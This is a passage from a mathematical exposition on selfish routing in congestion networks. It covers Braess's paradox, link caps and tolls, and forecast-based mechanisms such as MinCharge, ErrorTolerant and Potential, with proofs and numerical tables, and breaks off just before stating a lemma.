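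On parallel links, freezing the flow on a link also freezes its users' travel time, and the designer can treat the remaining links as a separate, smaller network. In Braess's network, the frozen users share the x links with everyone else, so their travel time still rises with demand. With a cap of 0.298, the shortcut route takes 0.60 when the shortcut fills up and 2 when the cap stops binding at demand 1.70, although the flow on that route stays constant in between.

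Caps on several links can also create new and much worse equilibria. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses add a direct link of constant latency M to Braess's network and cap both x links at 1/2, their optimal flow at demand 1. Suppose half the traffic takes the shortcut route. It fills both x links, so the other half must take the direct link, and the total latency is (M + 1)/2. The optimum is 3/2, so the ratio of this latency to the optimum grows without bound as M increases. The flow is a user equilibrium because every alternative to the direct link is full and no one on the shortcut route would gain by switching.

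Without the capacities, the equilibrium cost would be 2 whenever M is at least 2. Capping each x link at its optimal flow does no harm on parallel links, but it makes the equilibrium much worse here because each user of the shortcut route uses capacity on two capped links. Capping only the shortcut avoids this because the outer routes always stay open.

### Designing for a known demand

Choosing which links to remove is computationally hard even when the designer knows the demand. Roughgarden's *On the severity of Braess's paradox* (2006) studies how to find the subnetwork whose equilibrium has the lowest total latency. For affine latencies, the Nash flow in the full network has at most 4/3 of the optimal total latency, so leaving the network as it is comes within a factor of 4/3 of the best subnetwork. No efficient algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than leaving the network as it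 is, assuming P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve.

Cole and colleagues extended this to constant charges that count as a cost. The same limit of 4/3 applies to computing the best charges, and on networks with affine latencies no charges achieve more than the best link removal. For arbitrary latency functions, Roughgarden built larger relatives of Braess's network in which removing some links cuts the total latency by a factor of up to half the number of nodes. Charges cannot exceed this maximum gain either, but on some networks they achieve far more than any link removal.

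These hardness results apply to link removals and constant charges, but not to caps. Caps can make the optimal flow for a known demand an equilibrium without a search for the best subnetwork, though other equilibria may also exist. The forecast-based designs for general networks rely on this property of caps.

### A fixed number of users

Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati obtained a guarantee for series-parallel networks in 2009, but in a different model. A known number n of players each choose one path, latencies can be any non-decreasing functions, and the cost of an outcome is the worst-off player's cost, not the total cost. Without intervention, the price of anarchy in this model is unbounded.

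Their mechanism computes an optimal set of paths and counts how many of them use each link. It leaves each link's latency unchanged up to that number of players and makes it very large beyond that. It gives links that the optimum does not use an even larger latency. On a series-parallel network, whatever paths the other n − 1 players choose, the remaining player can find a path with room on every link, so at equilibrium no link carries more players than in the optimum. This keeps the worst-off player's latency within a factor n of the optimum.

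The factor n is the best possible for mechanisms that treat all players alike. An example is a network of n pairs of parallel links in a row. In each pair, the upper link has latency 0 for up to n − 1 players and latency a if all n use it, and the lower link always has latency a. In the optimum, the players take turns using the lower link, so each has a total latency of a. But at least one player must incur latency a in every pair, and raising latencies cannot prevent an equilibrium in which it is the same player each time, for a total of n · a.

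The 2004 conference paper claimed the factor n for all networks with a single source and destination. An anonymous reviewer of the journal version found a counterexample with four players, which Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati published along with the corrected theorem. In the bad equilibrium, every player crosses two overloaded links, and any route a player could switch to alone also crosses at least two links that are overloaded or would become so. The worst-off player's cost can then be arbitrarily high, compared with 11 in the optimum. The capacitated version of Braess's network fails in the same way, because each cap is right by itself but the players can use up the capacity in a combination that blocks the good routes.

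### General networks with unknown demand

No later work seems to have filled the gap for continuous traffic. Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2026) cite work showing that, under certain conditions, general networks have tolls that stay optimal at every demand. But those results do not count the toll as a cost, so they give no bound on the engineered price of anarchy.

For affine latencies on general networks, the only proven guarantee without a forecast is therefore 4/3, which holds without modifying the network, and the lower bound of 1.191 for two parallel links applies here too. A cap lowers the ratio in Braess's network from 4/3 to 1.08, so this network does not rule out a better guarantee. But finding that cap required calculating the equilibrium at every demand, and no known rule gives suitable caps for an arbitrary network.

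## A latency step placed by a demand forecast

Operators who count traffic usually have some idea of how much demand to expect. Caps can enforce the optimal flow at a demand known in advance, but they can do harm if the forecast is wrong. In July 2025, George Christodoulou, Vasilis Christoforidis, Alkmini Sgouritsa and Ioannis Vlachos presented MinCharge, a mechanism for parallel links that uses a demand forecast. The equilibrium is optimal if the forecast is exact, and on links with affine latencies its total latency is at most twice the optimum however inaccurate the forecast is. No mechanism that is optimal at the forecast demand has a better guarantee.

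A learning-augmented algorithm receives a prediction of its input that may be wrong. Here the prediction is a single number, the demand forecast r̄, which the designer receives before fixing the latencies. The other rules are those Christodoulou and colleagues set in 2012, and an adversary still picks the actual demand r. The ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost now depends on both r and r̄. The mechanism's consistency is the worst ratio when r = r̄, and its robustness is the worst ratio over all pairs. A mechanism is simply called consistent if the ratio is 1 whenever the forecast is exact.

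### The construction

MinCharge has four steps.

1. Compute the optimal flow for demand r̄, and write f̄_i for the amount it puts on link i.
2. Let L be the highest latency on any link that this flow uses.
3. On each used link whose latency is below L, keep the original latency up to the flow f̄_i. Above f̄_i, raise it to L, and return to the original function once that function reaches L by itself.
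4. Leave all other links alone.

For affine latencies, L is the latency of the top link in use. All used links have the same marginal cost M = 2a_i·f̄_i + b_i, so link i has latency (M + b_i)/2, which increases with b_i. If k is the top link in use, L = (M + b_k)/2.

The modified latency has the same shape as the temporary step on two links, but the demand forecast determines the threshold. L is the smallest jump that keeps users of the slowest link from switching.

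The step rises from L to L + ε, for an arbitrarily small ε, to keep the equilibrium unique. The calculations below omit ε because its effect on costs is negligible.

In Pigou's network, any forecast above 1/2, even a wrong one, has the same effect as the permanent cap of 1/2, because link 2 never takes longer than 1. If the forecast is 1/2 or less, the optimal flow uses only link 1, so the designer changes nothing.

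### The example network with a forecast of 1

Suppose the forecast is 1 for the example network, whose links have latencies x and 1 + x/9. The optimal flow puts 0.55 on link 1 and 0.45 on link 2, and their latencies are 0.55 and 1.05. L is therefore 1.05, and link 1 gets a latency of 1.05 for flows between 0.55 and 1.05.

| Demand r | Ratio, no change | Ratio, MinCharge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.007 | 1.007 |
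| 0.75 | 1.111 | 1.001 |
| 1 | 1.290 | 1 |
| just above 1 | 1.290 | 1.355 |
| 1.25 | 1.213 | 1.243 |
| 1.5 | 1.167 | 1.167 |
| 2 | 1.114 | 1.114 |

Up to demand 0.55, everyone takes link 1. Between demand 0.55 and 1, additional users prefer link 2, whose latency is at most 1.05. At demand 1 the equilibrium is the optimal flow, with a total latency of 0.775.

Once demand passes 1, sending the extra traffic over link 2 would raise its latency above 1.05, so some users enter link 1, whose latency jumps from 0.55 to 1.05. The total latency jumps from 0.775 to 1.05, whereas it would be 1 in the unmodified network. Further traffic goes to link 1, where the latency stays at 1.05 until the link carries 1.05 at demand 1.5. Beyond that demand, the network behaves as if it had not been modified.

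MinCharge therefore helps between demands 0.55 and 1, does harm between 1 and 1.5, and makes no difference elsewhere.

### Which mechanisms are optimal at the forecast

On parallel links, two conditions describe every consistent mechanism:

- Each link in use has its original latency at the flow f̄_i.
- Each link in use whose latency is below L has a latency of at least L as soon as its flow exceeds f̄_i.

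The result holds for all non-decreasing latencies, not only affine ones. The proof below assumes that the optimal flow for r̄ and the equilibrium are both unique.

To see that the conditions are necessary, take a consistent mechanism and let f̂ be its equilibrium at demand r̄. Writing C for cost under the original latencies and Ĉ for cost under the modified ones,

C_opt(r̄) = Ĉ(f̂) ≥ C(f̂) ≥ C_opt(r̄).

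Both inequalities must be equalities. The second equality implies that f̂ is the optimal flow, and the first implies that the links f̂ uses have no added latency. If one of these links had a latency below L just above f̄_i, users of the slowest link would switch to it, and f̂ would not be an equilibrium.

For the converse, suppose a mechanism satisfies both conditions. At the optimal flow, nobody's trip takes longer than L. A user who switched to another link in use would have a trip of at least L, either by the second condition or because that link already has latency L. An unused link also takes at least L, since otherwise moving a few users there from the slowest link would save them time and slow nobody down, and the flow would not be optimal. The optimal flow is therefore an equilibrium, and its cost is C_opt(r̄).

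The conditions allow any jump of height L or more, including a step to twice L or a permanent cap at f̄_i. The choice has no effect when demand matches the forecast, but it determines what happens when demand is higher.

### Why the ratio never exceeds 2

If demand is at most r̄, the ratio is at most 4/3. The equilibrium flow on each link grows with demand and equals f̄_i at demand r̄, so no link carries more than f̄_i at lower demand. The same is true of the optimal flow. Nobody experiences a raised latency, and the mechanism works as a set of caps.

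If a link carries more traffic in the optimal flow f* than in the equilibrium f for the same demand, it must have spare room under its cap in f. No traffic would gain by switching to it, so it is at least as slow as every link in use. Rerouting the traffic from f to f* therefore cannot lower the total latency when each link's latency is held at its equilibrium value. The short proof of the 4/3 bound for affine latencies needs only this inequality, so its remaining steps apply unchanged.

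If demand exceeds r̄, suppose first that the latency of the top link k rises with flow. At least one link then carries more than f̄_i, and its users have a latency slightly above L. They would switch to any cheaper link that was still at its threshold, because the step there starts at exactly L. All the cheaper links therefore pass their thresholds together, and everyone's trip takes L. This lasts until the flow on each cheaper link has grown so much that its original latency is L. In this range the ratio is

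r · L / C_opt(r).

It is highest just above r̄, because the average latency of the optimal flow never falls as demand grows. If we multiply an optimal flow by t < 1, no link carries more than before, so no trip takes longer and the total latency is at most t times the original.

The last step is to bound r̄ · L / C_opt(r̄). In the optimal flow, link i has latency (M + b_i)/2, which is at least M/2. L is at most M, because a link's latency never exceeds its marginal cost. Every trip in the optimal flow therefore takes at least L/2, so C_opt(r̄) ≥ r̄ · L/2 and the ratio is at most 2.

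If the top link has a constant latency, as in Pigou's network, it takes all the additional traffic. No trip takes longer than L, so the same bound applies. At demands beyond the range where the step affects the equilibrium, the equilibrium is the unmodified Nash flow and the ratio is again at most 4/3.

With more than two links, the latencies of all the faster links jump at the same demand. If the example network gains a third link with latency 2 + x/90 and the forecast is 11, the optimal flow puts 1.055, 4.995 and 4.95 on the three links, with latencies 1.055, 1.555 and 2.055. Just above demand 11, every trip takes 2.055 and the ratio is 1.186, compared with 1.155 in the unmodified network. The ratio stays higher than in the unmodified network up to demand 16.5. This forecast also leaves the ratio's other peak, at demand 1, unchanged at 1.290, because link 1's threshold is 1.055.

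### Forecasts that are too low and too high

In every two-link network where link 1 takes no time when empty, the ratio approaches its bound of 2 if the forecast is just above the demand at which the optimal flow starts to use link 2. In the example network, this demand is 1/2. The table shows what happens in that network for other forecasts, when demand equals the forecast or slightly exceeds it.

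| Forecast r̄ | L | Ratio at r̄, no change | Ratio at r̄, MinCharge | Ratio just above r̄, MinCharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just above 0.5 | 1.000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.025 | 1.111 | 1 | 1.519 |
| 1 | 1.050 | 1.290 | 1 | 1.355 |
| 2 | 1.150 | 1.114 | 1 | 1.165 |
| 5 | 1.450 | 1.033 | 1 | 1.070 |
| 10 | 1.950 | 1.012 | 1 | 1.039 |

With a forecast just above 0.5, MinCharge gains almost nothing, since selfish routing is nearly optimal at that demand, and it could double the total latency. If demand is equally likely to be slightly below or above the forecast, the average ratio under MinCharge is lower than in the unmodified network for forecasts of 1 and 2, but higher for forecasts of 0.75, 5 and 10.

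In the example network, the harm always covers demands between the forecast and 1/2 above it. In the optimal flow, link 1's latency is exactly 1/2 lower than link 2's, so link 1 needs 1/2 more traffic before the two latencies are equal.

A forecast that is too high does much less damage than one that is too low. If the forecast is 2 and the actual demand is 1, link 1 freezes at 0.65 instead of 0.55 and the ratio is 1.014. If the forecast is 1 and the actual demand is slightly higher, the ratio is 1.355. A designer who is unsure should therefore round the forecast up, but not too far. At forecasts of 5.5 or more, the threshold on link 1 is at least 1, so the mechanism has no effect at demand 1, where it is needed most.

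### Why no consistent mechanism can do better

The lower bound uses a demand forecast of 1 and two links with latencies x and 2x + 2 − 3δ, for a tiny δ > 0. The optimal flow for demand 1 puts δ/2 on link 2, whose latency is then 2 − 2δ. Any consistent mechanism must therefore raise the latency of link 1 to at least 2 − 2δ as soon as its flow exceeds 1 − δ/2. In the limit as δ goes to 0, the latency of link 1 jumps from 1 to at least 2 once its flow exceeds 1.

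The designer can still choose a higher jump, which postpones the moment when link 1 takes more traffic. Suppose this happens when link 2 carries a flow of f₂. Link 2 then has latency at least 2 + 2f₂. Its users did not move to link 1 until now, so link 1 must be at least that slow just above its threshold. Once users do enter link 1, everyone's trip takes at least 2(1 + f₂), and the total is at least

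2(1 + f₂)².

Under the original latencies, sending all traffic over link 1 would give a total latency of (1 + f₂)². The optimal total latency is no higher, so the ratio is at least 2 for every f₂. If link 1 never takes more traffic, the ratio tends to 3 as demand grows. MinCharge corresponds to f₂ = 0 and has a ratio of exactly 2.

This argument needs a second link whose latency rises steeply. Postponing the jump does not help because link 2 is twice as steep as link 1, which makes it a poor place for additional traffic. If link 2 is less than twice as steep, a higher jump keeps the ratio below 2 for every forecast. With latencies x and 1 + x/q, the threshold is q = 1/2, where the worst ratio of the unmodified network is only 12/11, or about 1.09. The networks that force a ratio of 2 on every consistent mechanism are therefore ones where the total latency of selfish routing is at most about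 9% above the optimum. The designer could leave these networks unmodified and accept a slightly suboptimal result at the forecast.

MinCharge is therefore the best consistent mechanism only in the worst case over all networks, and it is far from the best in the example network. With a forecast of 1, raising the latency of link 1 to 2.19 instead of 1.05 for flows above 0.55 still keeps the ratio at exactly 1 when the forecast is exact. Link 1 then stays frozen until demand reaches about 11.25, and the ratio never exceeds 1.092, compared with 1.355 for MinCharge. The best step without a forecast has a worst ratio of 1.083 on this network, so requiring a ratio of 1 at demand 1 raises the worst ratio by only about 0.009.

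### Constant tolls for a known demand

The factor of 2 also appears with an older device, constant tolls, when the designer is certain that demand is r̄. With a toll of L − ℓ_i(f̄_i) on each faster link, latency plus toll equals L on every link in use at the optimal flow, so that flow is an equilibrium. Smaller tolls would not stop more users from moving to the faster links. If tolls count as a cost, the total cost is r̄ · L, which is at most twice the optimum by the inequality already proved.

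The bound holds on any network with affine latencies if the designer charges every link e the marginal-cost toll at the optimal flow, a_e · f̄_e. Total latency plus tolls is then the sum of f̄_e · (2a_e · f̄_e + b_e), which is at most twice the sum of f̄_e · (a_e · f̄_e + b_e).

Enforcing the optimum with such tolls can therefore give a higher total cost than using no tolls, which gives at most 4/3 of the optimal cost. In the example network at demand 1, the toll on link 1 is 0.5 and the total cost is 1.05, compared with 1 without tolls.

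MinCharge has the same total cost just above the forecast as the toll has at the forecast, because both make everyone bear L. But MinCharge adds delay only when demand exceeds the forecast, so at the forecast a trip on link 1 still costs 0.55. The difference is proportionally larger at low demand. If only 0.1 units of traffic arrive, the toll raises the cost of each trip from 0.1 to 0.6, while MinCharge has no effect.

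### Steeper latencies

The 2025 work proved the factor of 2 for affine latencies. The 2026 Web Conference version also covers polynomial latencies of degree d with non-negative coefficients. Christodoulou and colleagues report in their October 2026 paper that, for these latencies, the best possible robustness of a consistent mechanism on parallel links is d + 1.

The proof of the upper bound is close to the affine proof, with d + 1 in place of the factor of 2, because the marginal cost on a polynomial link of degree d is at most d + 1 times the latency. Every trip in the optimal flow therefore takes at least M/(d + 1) ≥ L/(d + 1), so the ratio just above the forecast is at most d + 1. At or below the forecast, the ratio is at most the ordinary price of anarchy for degree d, which is smaller than d + 1.

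The two-link instance also generalises to latencies x^d and (d + 1)(1 + x)^d, with the constant term of the second lowered by a tiny amount and the forecast again equal to 1. If link 2 carries f₂ when link 1 takes more traffic, everyone's trip takes at least about (d + 1)(1 + f₂)^d. Sending everyone over link 1 would originally have given a total latency of (1 + f₂)^{d+1}, so the ratio of total latencies is at least about d + 1. For d = 1, the links are those of the affine case.

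| Degree d | Worst ratio without a mechanism | Best robustness of a consistent mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 4 |

The gap widens with d, because the unmodified ratio grows only in proportion to d/ln d. Requiring a perfect result at the forecast demand is therefore riskier on roads where travel time rises steeply with traffic. Standard road models often use polynomials of degree 4.

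These guarantees depend on the links being parallel. In general congestion games, users choose sets of resources that may overlap. For these games, Christodoulou and colleagues prove in the same October 2026 paper that no mechanism can make every equilibrium optimal when the forecast is exact and also keep the worst ratio bounded when the forecast is wrong.

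## A latency step that tolerates a chosen forecast error

With MinCharge, the total latency can jump when demand exceeds the forecast r̄ even slightly. In the example network with a forecast of 1, it rises from 0.775 to 1.05. The 2025 paper that introduced MinCharge also presents a second mechanism, ErrorTolerant, which delays the jump until demand exceeds r̄ + η̄, where η̄ is an error margin the designer chooses.

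Other algorithms that rely on predictions have the same weakness. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) reports that even an algorithm with the best possible combination of consistency and robustness may not limit the loss from a small prediction error. Its example is one-way trading, where a trader decides when to sell as prices change.

### The construction

ErrorTolerant differs from MinCharge only in the height of the step. Let f̄_i be the optimal flow on link i at the forecast, and let k be the last link that this flow uses. The designer computes the latency that link k and the links above it would have if selfish users sent a flow of f̄_k + η̄ over only those links. This latency, L_η̄, is the height of the step on each link below k.

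While demand exceeds the forecast by at most η̄, link k and the links above it can carry the excess without becoming slower than L_η̄. Nobody on them gains by moving to a link below k, so those lower links stay frozen. Setting η̄ = 0 gives MinCharge, and an unlimited η̄ gives a permanent cap at f̄_i on every link i below k.

In the example network with a forecast of 1, the optimal flow puts 0.55 on link 1 and 0.45 on link 2, so L_η̄ = 1.05 + η̄/9. A margin of 0.5 raises the step from 1.05 to 1.106, and a margin of 10 raises it to 2.161. Adding a third link with latency 2 + x/90 would lower the step needed for a margin of 10 to 2.015, because that link would take part of the excess.

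### Which mechanisms tolerate an error

Christodoulou and colleagues call a mechanism error tolerant if its ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost changes continuously with demand as long as demand is within η̄ of the forecast. They prove that a mechanism for parallel links is both consistent and error tolerant exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Every link in use at the forecast has its original latency at the flow f̄_i.
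- Just above f̄_i, every link below k has a latency of at least L_η̄, computed with the modified latencies of link k and the links above it.
- No link's latency jumps within the range of flows that the link carries while demand is within the margin.

The excess has to go to link k and higher links because consistency already forces a latency jump on the faster links. If any of the excess entered one of those, the jump would raise the latency of everyone already on it, and the total latency would jump too. Link k doesn't need a jump because it is already the slowest link in use, and neither do the links above it, which are empty and at least as slow.

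The designer can always direct the excess this way on parallel links, but in general no mechanism can be both consistent and error tolerant in networks with several origins and destinations.

Continuity alone does not guarantee a small ratio. In the example network with a forecast of 5.5, a margin of 4.5 covers demand 1, but the ratio at that demand is still 1.290, the same as without a mechanism.

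### Two links inside the margin

Take latencies x and ax + b, so that a = 1/q. Let η = r − r̄ be the actual error, which is negative if demand falls short of the forecast. While link 1 is frozen, its flow stays at f̄₁, but its optimal flow changes by a/(a + 1) for every unit of demand. Link 1 therefore differs from its optimal flow by aη/(a + 1). The excess cost is a + 1 times the square of this difference, which gives

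ePoA(r, r̄) = 1 + a²η² / ((a + 1) · C_opt(r)).

This holds for demands from the point where link 1 reaches its threshold up to r̄ + η̄. The formula does not include the margin, because the height of the step has no effect until users reach it.

The loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors do little harm if link 2 is flat. If link 2 is steep, freezing link 1 forces the excess traffic onto link 2, where latency rises quickly. With latencies x and 1 + 3x, a forecast just above 1/2 and demand 1, the ratio is 1.6, while in the unmodified network it never exceeds 1.067.

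### Past the margin

Just above r̄ + η̄, link 1 jumps and every trip takes L_η̄. As with MinCharge, the ratio is then r · L_η̄ / C_opt(r). It falls as demand grows, until the network returns to its unmodified equilibrium. The peak is therefore at the edge of the margin, and it is highest when the forecast is just above b/2, where the optimal flow starts to use link 2. With u = η̄/b, the peak for that forecast is

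(4au² + (4 + 2a)u + 2) / (4au²/(a + 1) + 4u + 1).

This equals 2 without a margin and tends to 1 + a as the margin grows. Christodoulou and colleagues show that it never exceeds max(2, 1 + a), which is therefore the guarantee for all demands, forecasts and margins.

| Margin η̄ (b = 1) | Peak, a = 1/9 | Peak, a = 1 | Peak, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.362 | 1.714 | 2.667 |
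| 1 | 1.235 | 1.714 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.153 | 1.765 | 3.333 |
| 10 | 1.095 | 1.917 | 3.818 |
| unlimited | 1.111 | 2 | 4 |

If a is 2 or more, a wider margin always makes the peak worse. If a is below 2, the peak first falls and then rises as the margin widens, reaching its lowest value at η̄ = b · (1 − a + √(3 − a))/(2a), which is about 11.6 in the example network.

A wider margin needs a higher step, so everyone's trip is longer when the step takes effect. But the step also takes effect at a higher demand, where the optimal flow is slower too. When the second link's latency is flat, the step hardly has to rise, and this second effect outweighs the first over a wide range of margins.

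### The example network

Here the forecast is 1, and the table shows the ratio for three margins.

| Demand r | No change | η̄ = 0.5 | η̄ = 2 | η̄ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.290 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.167 | 1.002 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| just above 1.5 | 1.167 | 1.228 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 2 | 1.114 | 1.120 | 1.006 | 1.006 |
| 3 | 1.067 | 1.067 | 1.013 | 1.013 |
| just above 3 | 1.067 | 1.067 | 1.131 | 1.013 |
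| 5 | 1.033 | 1.033 | 1.033 | 1.026 |
| 11 | 1.010 | 1.010 | 1.010 | 1.051 |
| just above 11 | 1.010 | 1.010 | 1.010 | 1.092 |
| 20 | 1.004 | 1.004 | 1.004 | 1.004 |

With a margin of 0.5, the equilibrium at demand 1.5 puts 0.55 on link 1 and 0.95 on link 2. The total travel time is 1.3528, against an optimum of 1.35. Just above demand 1.5, every trip takes 1.106 and the total rises to 1.658. From there up to demand 2.06 the mechanism makes the total worse, and beyond 2.06 it has no effect.

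Even a margin of 0.5 lowers the peak ratio from MinCharge's 1.355 to 1.228. The best margin for this forecast, about 10.25, gives the step of 2.19 that keeps the ratio below 1.092 at every demand.

The ratio does not reflect all the harm of a wide margin. At the edge, total latency jumps by 0.55 · (0.5 + η̄/9), which is 0.31 for a margin of 0.5 and 0.89 for a margin of 10. The length of the range of demands in which the step delays everyone also grows from 0.56 to 1.61.

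If the margin is very wide, the frozen network can cost more than the unmodified one even before the jump. The frozen network's cost exceeds the optimum by η²/90, while the unmodified network's cost exceeds it by 9/40 at every demand from 1 upwards. These are equal at an error of 4.5, so past demand 5.5 the designer would do better not to freeze link 1. For two links in general, the break-even error is b/(2a). A margin of 4.5 gives a peak of 1.100, which is less than 0.01 above the lowest possible worst ratio.

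### More than two links

For any number of parallel links, Christodoulou and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most

2 + 2η̄ · a_k/b_k

at every demand. Past the margin, every trip takes L_η̄, which is at most L + a_k · η̄, where L is the latency of link k at the forecast. In the optimal flow at the forecast, every trip takes at least L/2. Dividing one by the other gives 2 + 2η̄ · a_k/L, and L is at least b_k.

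According to the survey, a bound that grows without limit with the forecast error gives no protection against a very bad forecast. The bound here avoids this problem because it depends on the margin the designer chose, not on the error that occurs.

The bound is loose, however, because the proof compares the long trips at the edge of the margin with the optimal flow at the forecast, where traffic is lighter. In the example network with a forecast of 1, the bound is 2.11 for a margin of 0.5 and 4.22 for a margin of 10, while the true worst ratios are 1.228 and 1.092. The true peak does not keep growing with the margin. If all latencies rise with flow, it tends to the combined efficiency of all links divided by the combined efficiency of link k and the links above it. For two links this limit is 1 + a.

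The bound inside the margin is also loose. The excess cost there is at most (a_max + a_k) · η², where a_max is the largest slope of any link. In the three-link network with latencies x, 1 + x/9 and 2 + x/90, a forecast of 11 and a margin of 2, this bound allows a ratio of 1.173 at demand 13. The actual ratio is 1.0002, because the optimum also sends almost all of the demand above the forecast over link 3.

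Just above demand 13, links 1 and 2 jump together. Every trip takes 2.077 and the ratio is 1.158, compared with 1.126 in the unmodified network. The harm lasts until demand reaches 18.7.

### Choosing the margin from past errors

An operator with past forecasts and demands can check how often and by how much demand exceeded the forecast. Only these errors matter for the margin, because no link passes its threshold when demand is below the forecast.

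A simple rule is to choose a margin that would have covered, say, 95% of past excesses. The step would then take effect on about one in twenty of the days when demand is above the forecast. Assuming a limit on the forecast error is a common way to make such algorithms less sensitive to it, but *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) cautions that this can lead to worse results over a large range of errors, notably when the forecast is accurate. ErrorTolerant avoids the problem with accurate forecasts, because it is optimal at the forecast whatever the margin. Its losses occur when demand exceeds the forecast. Past the margin, the step delays everyone, and if the margin is wide, the frozen links also carry too little traffic at demands within it.

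The analysis does not show how much a given margin affects average performance, because consistency, robustness and error tolerance all describe the worst case. This is typical of the field. Benomar and Perchet noted in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) that nobody had yet studied average performance over the forecast error.

The expected total latency is easy to compute for two links. Suppose the forecast in the example network is 1 and actual demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3. The average total latency is 2.233 without a mechanism and 2.241 with MinCharge. A margin of 0.5 lowers it to 2.190, and a margin of 2 lowers it to 2.023, close to the optimal average of 2.008.

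More generally, widening the margin slightly affects the average in two ways. It removes the jump on days at the old edge of the margin, which saves 0.55 · (0.5 + η̄/9) on each of them. It also lengthens every trip by a ninth of the widening on days just past the margin, over a stretch of demand 0.5 + η̄/9 long. If larger excesses are never more likely than smaller ones, the saving outweighs the added travel time as long as a ninth of the average demand in that stretch is below 0.55, which holds up to a margin of about 3.5. The designer should then choose a margin at least that wide, although it is several times the forecast itself.

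The conclusion changes if excesses cluster around one value. Suppose demand is usually 1 but rises to 2 on days with a football match. Any margin of at least 1 keeps the ratio on those days at or below 1.006. A margin slightly below 1 gives a ratio of 1.176, worse than the unmodified network's 1.114. A margin of 0.4 also gives 1.114, because the network returns to its unmodified equilibrium once demand reaches 1.94.

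## Forecast-based thresholds in general networks

The forecast-based designs for parallel links depend on every route being a single link. In *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou and colleagues present Potential, a forecast-based mechanism for any network whose latencies are polynomials with non-negative coefficients. Traffic may have several origins and destinations, so the forecast r̄ is now a list of demands, one for each origin–destination pair.

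The designer also chooses a confidence parameter β, which sets how much to trust the forecast. A higher β lowers the cost of one particular equilibrium when the forecast is exact, but raises the bound on the cost when the forecast is wrong.

### The potential function

The mechanism takes its name from the potential function, the sum of areas under the latency functions that a Nash flow minimises. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, derives it by working backwards from the optimum. In an optimal flow, which minimises the sum of x · ℓ_e(x), all paths in use between the same two points have the same marginal cost. A Nash flow satisfies the same condition with latencies in place of marginal costs, so it should minimise a sum of functions whose derivatives are the latencies:

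Φ(f) = Σ ∫₀^{f_e} ℓ_e(x) dx.

A flow minimising Φ is an equilibrium on any network, by the same argument as for parallel links but with paths in place of links. If latencies are continuous and non-decreasing, every equilibrium also minimises Φ, because Φ is then convex and a flow that no small shift can improve is a global minimum.

In Pigou's network at demand 1, where x is the flow on link 1, Φ is x²/2 + 1 − x. It is smallest at the Nash flow, x = 1, while the total latency, x² + 1 − x, is smallest at x = 1/2.

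The potential also gives a quick bound on the price of anarchy. On an affine link, the area under the latency function is ax²/2 + bx, which is at least half of the link's total latency ax² + bx and never more than all of it. For a Nash flow f and an optimal flow f*,

C(f) ≤ 2Φ(f) ≤ 2Φ(f*) ≤ 2C(f*).

For polynomials of degree d, the factor is d + 1. These bounds are weaker than the exact ones (4/3 for affine latencies), but the argument relies only on the flow minimising the potential, so it still works when latencies are discontinuous.

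### The construction for affine latencies

For affine latencies, β lies between 1 and 2. Let

h_e(x) = βa_e·x + b_e

be a steeper version of link e's latency. The designer then takes two steps:

1. Find the flow f̄ that minimises the potential under the latencies h_e when demand equals the forecast.
2. Leave each link's latency at ℓ_e(x) up to the flow f̄_e, and switch it to h_e(x) above that flow.

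With β = 1, the mechanism changes nothing. With β = 2, h_e is the marginal cost 2a_e·x + b_e, so f̄ is the optimal flow at the forecast demand. For any β, f̄ is the Nash flow for β times the forecast demand, divided by β, because βa_e·x²/2 + b_e·x equals 1/β times the area under the latency function a_e·x + b_e from 0 to βx. For β = 2, this is the halving rule of Cominetti and colleagues.

When traffic on a link exceeds its threshold, the amount f̄ assigns to it, each user is delayed by an extra (β − 1)·a_e·x. This is β − 1 times the marginal-cost toll, imposed as delay instead of money.

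The flow f̄ is close to an equilibrium even without the mechanism, because h_e is at most β times ℓ_e, so no user could shorten their trip by more than a factor β by switching. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, studied users who tolerate such a gap and found that this tolerance allows better outcomes. Potential produces the same outcome with users who have no tolerance, because the jump in latency removes the gain from switching.

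### Why the threshold flow stays an equilibrium

Φ̂ denotes the potential under the modified latencies, and Φ^h denotes the potential under the latencies h. Suppose demand equals the forecast and the traffic moves from f̄ to some other flow.

- On links that gain traffic, the modified latency is h_e, so Φ̂ and Φ^h rise by the same amount.
- On links that lose traffic, Φ̂ falls by an area under ℓ_e and Φ^h falls by the corresponding area under h_e, which is at least as large.

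Φ̂ therefore changes by at least as much as Φ^h, which cannot fall because f̄ minimises it. So f̄ also minimises Φ̂ and is a user equilibrium of the modified network. Under f̄, no link carries more than its threshold, so nobody bears any added delay.

The argument works for every non-decreasing h_e that is at least ℓ_e everywhere. MinCharge, the mechanism for parallel links, has the same form if h_e is the larger of L and ℓ_e, where L is the highest latency on any link in use at the forecast.

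The cost of f̄ then follows from a short calculation. Because f̄ is a Nash flow for h, rerouting the demand as in the optimal flow f* cannot reduce the total at the latencies h_e(f̄_e):

Σ (βa_e·f̄_e² + b_e·f̄_e) ≤ Σ (βa_e·f̄_e·f*_e + b_e·f*_e).

Divide by β and replace each product f̄_e·f*_e by the larger quantity βf̄_e²/4 + f*_e²/β. Collecting terms gives (1 − β/4) · C(f̄) ≤ C(f*)/β, or

C(f̄) ≤ 4/((4 − β)β) · C(f*).

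This bound is tight for Potential in a variant of Pigou's network with latencies x and β and a forecast of 1. All traffic takes link 1 under f̄, because βx ≤ β for all x ≤ 1, and the total latency is 1. The optimal flow puts β/2 on link 1 and has a total latency of β(4 − β)/4.

### A bound for every equilibrium

When the forecast is wrong, traffic may exceed the thresholds on some links and not on others. Christodoulou and colleagues handle all cases with one inequality, the lifting lemma. If f is any equilibrium of the modified network at any demand, and f* is any flow for the same demand, then

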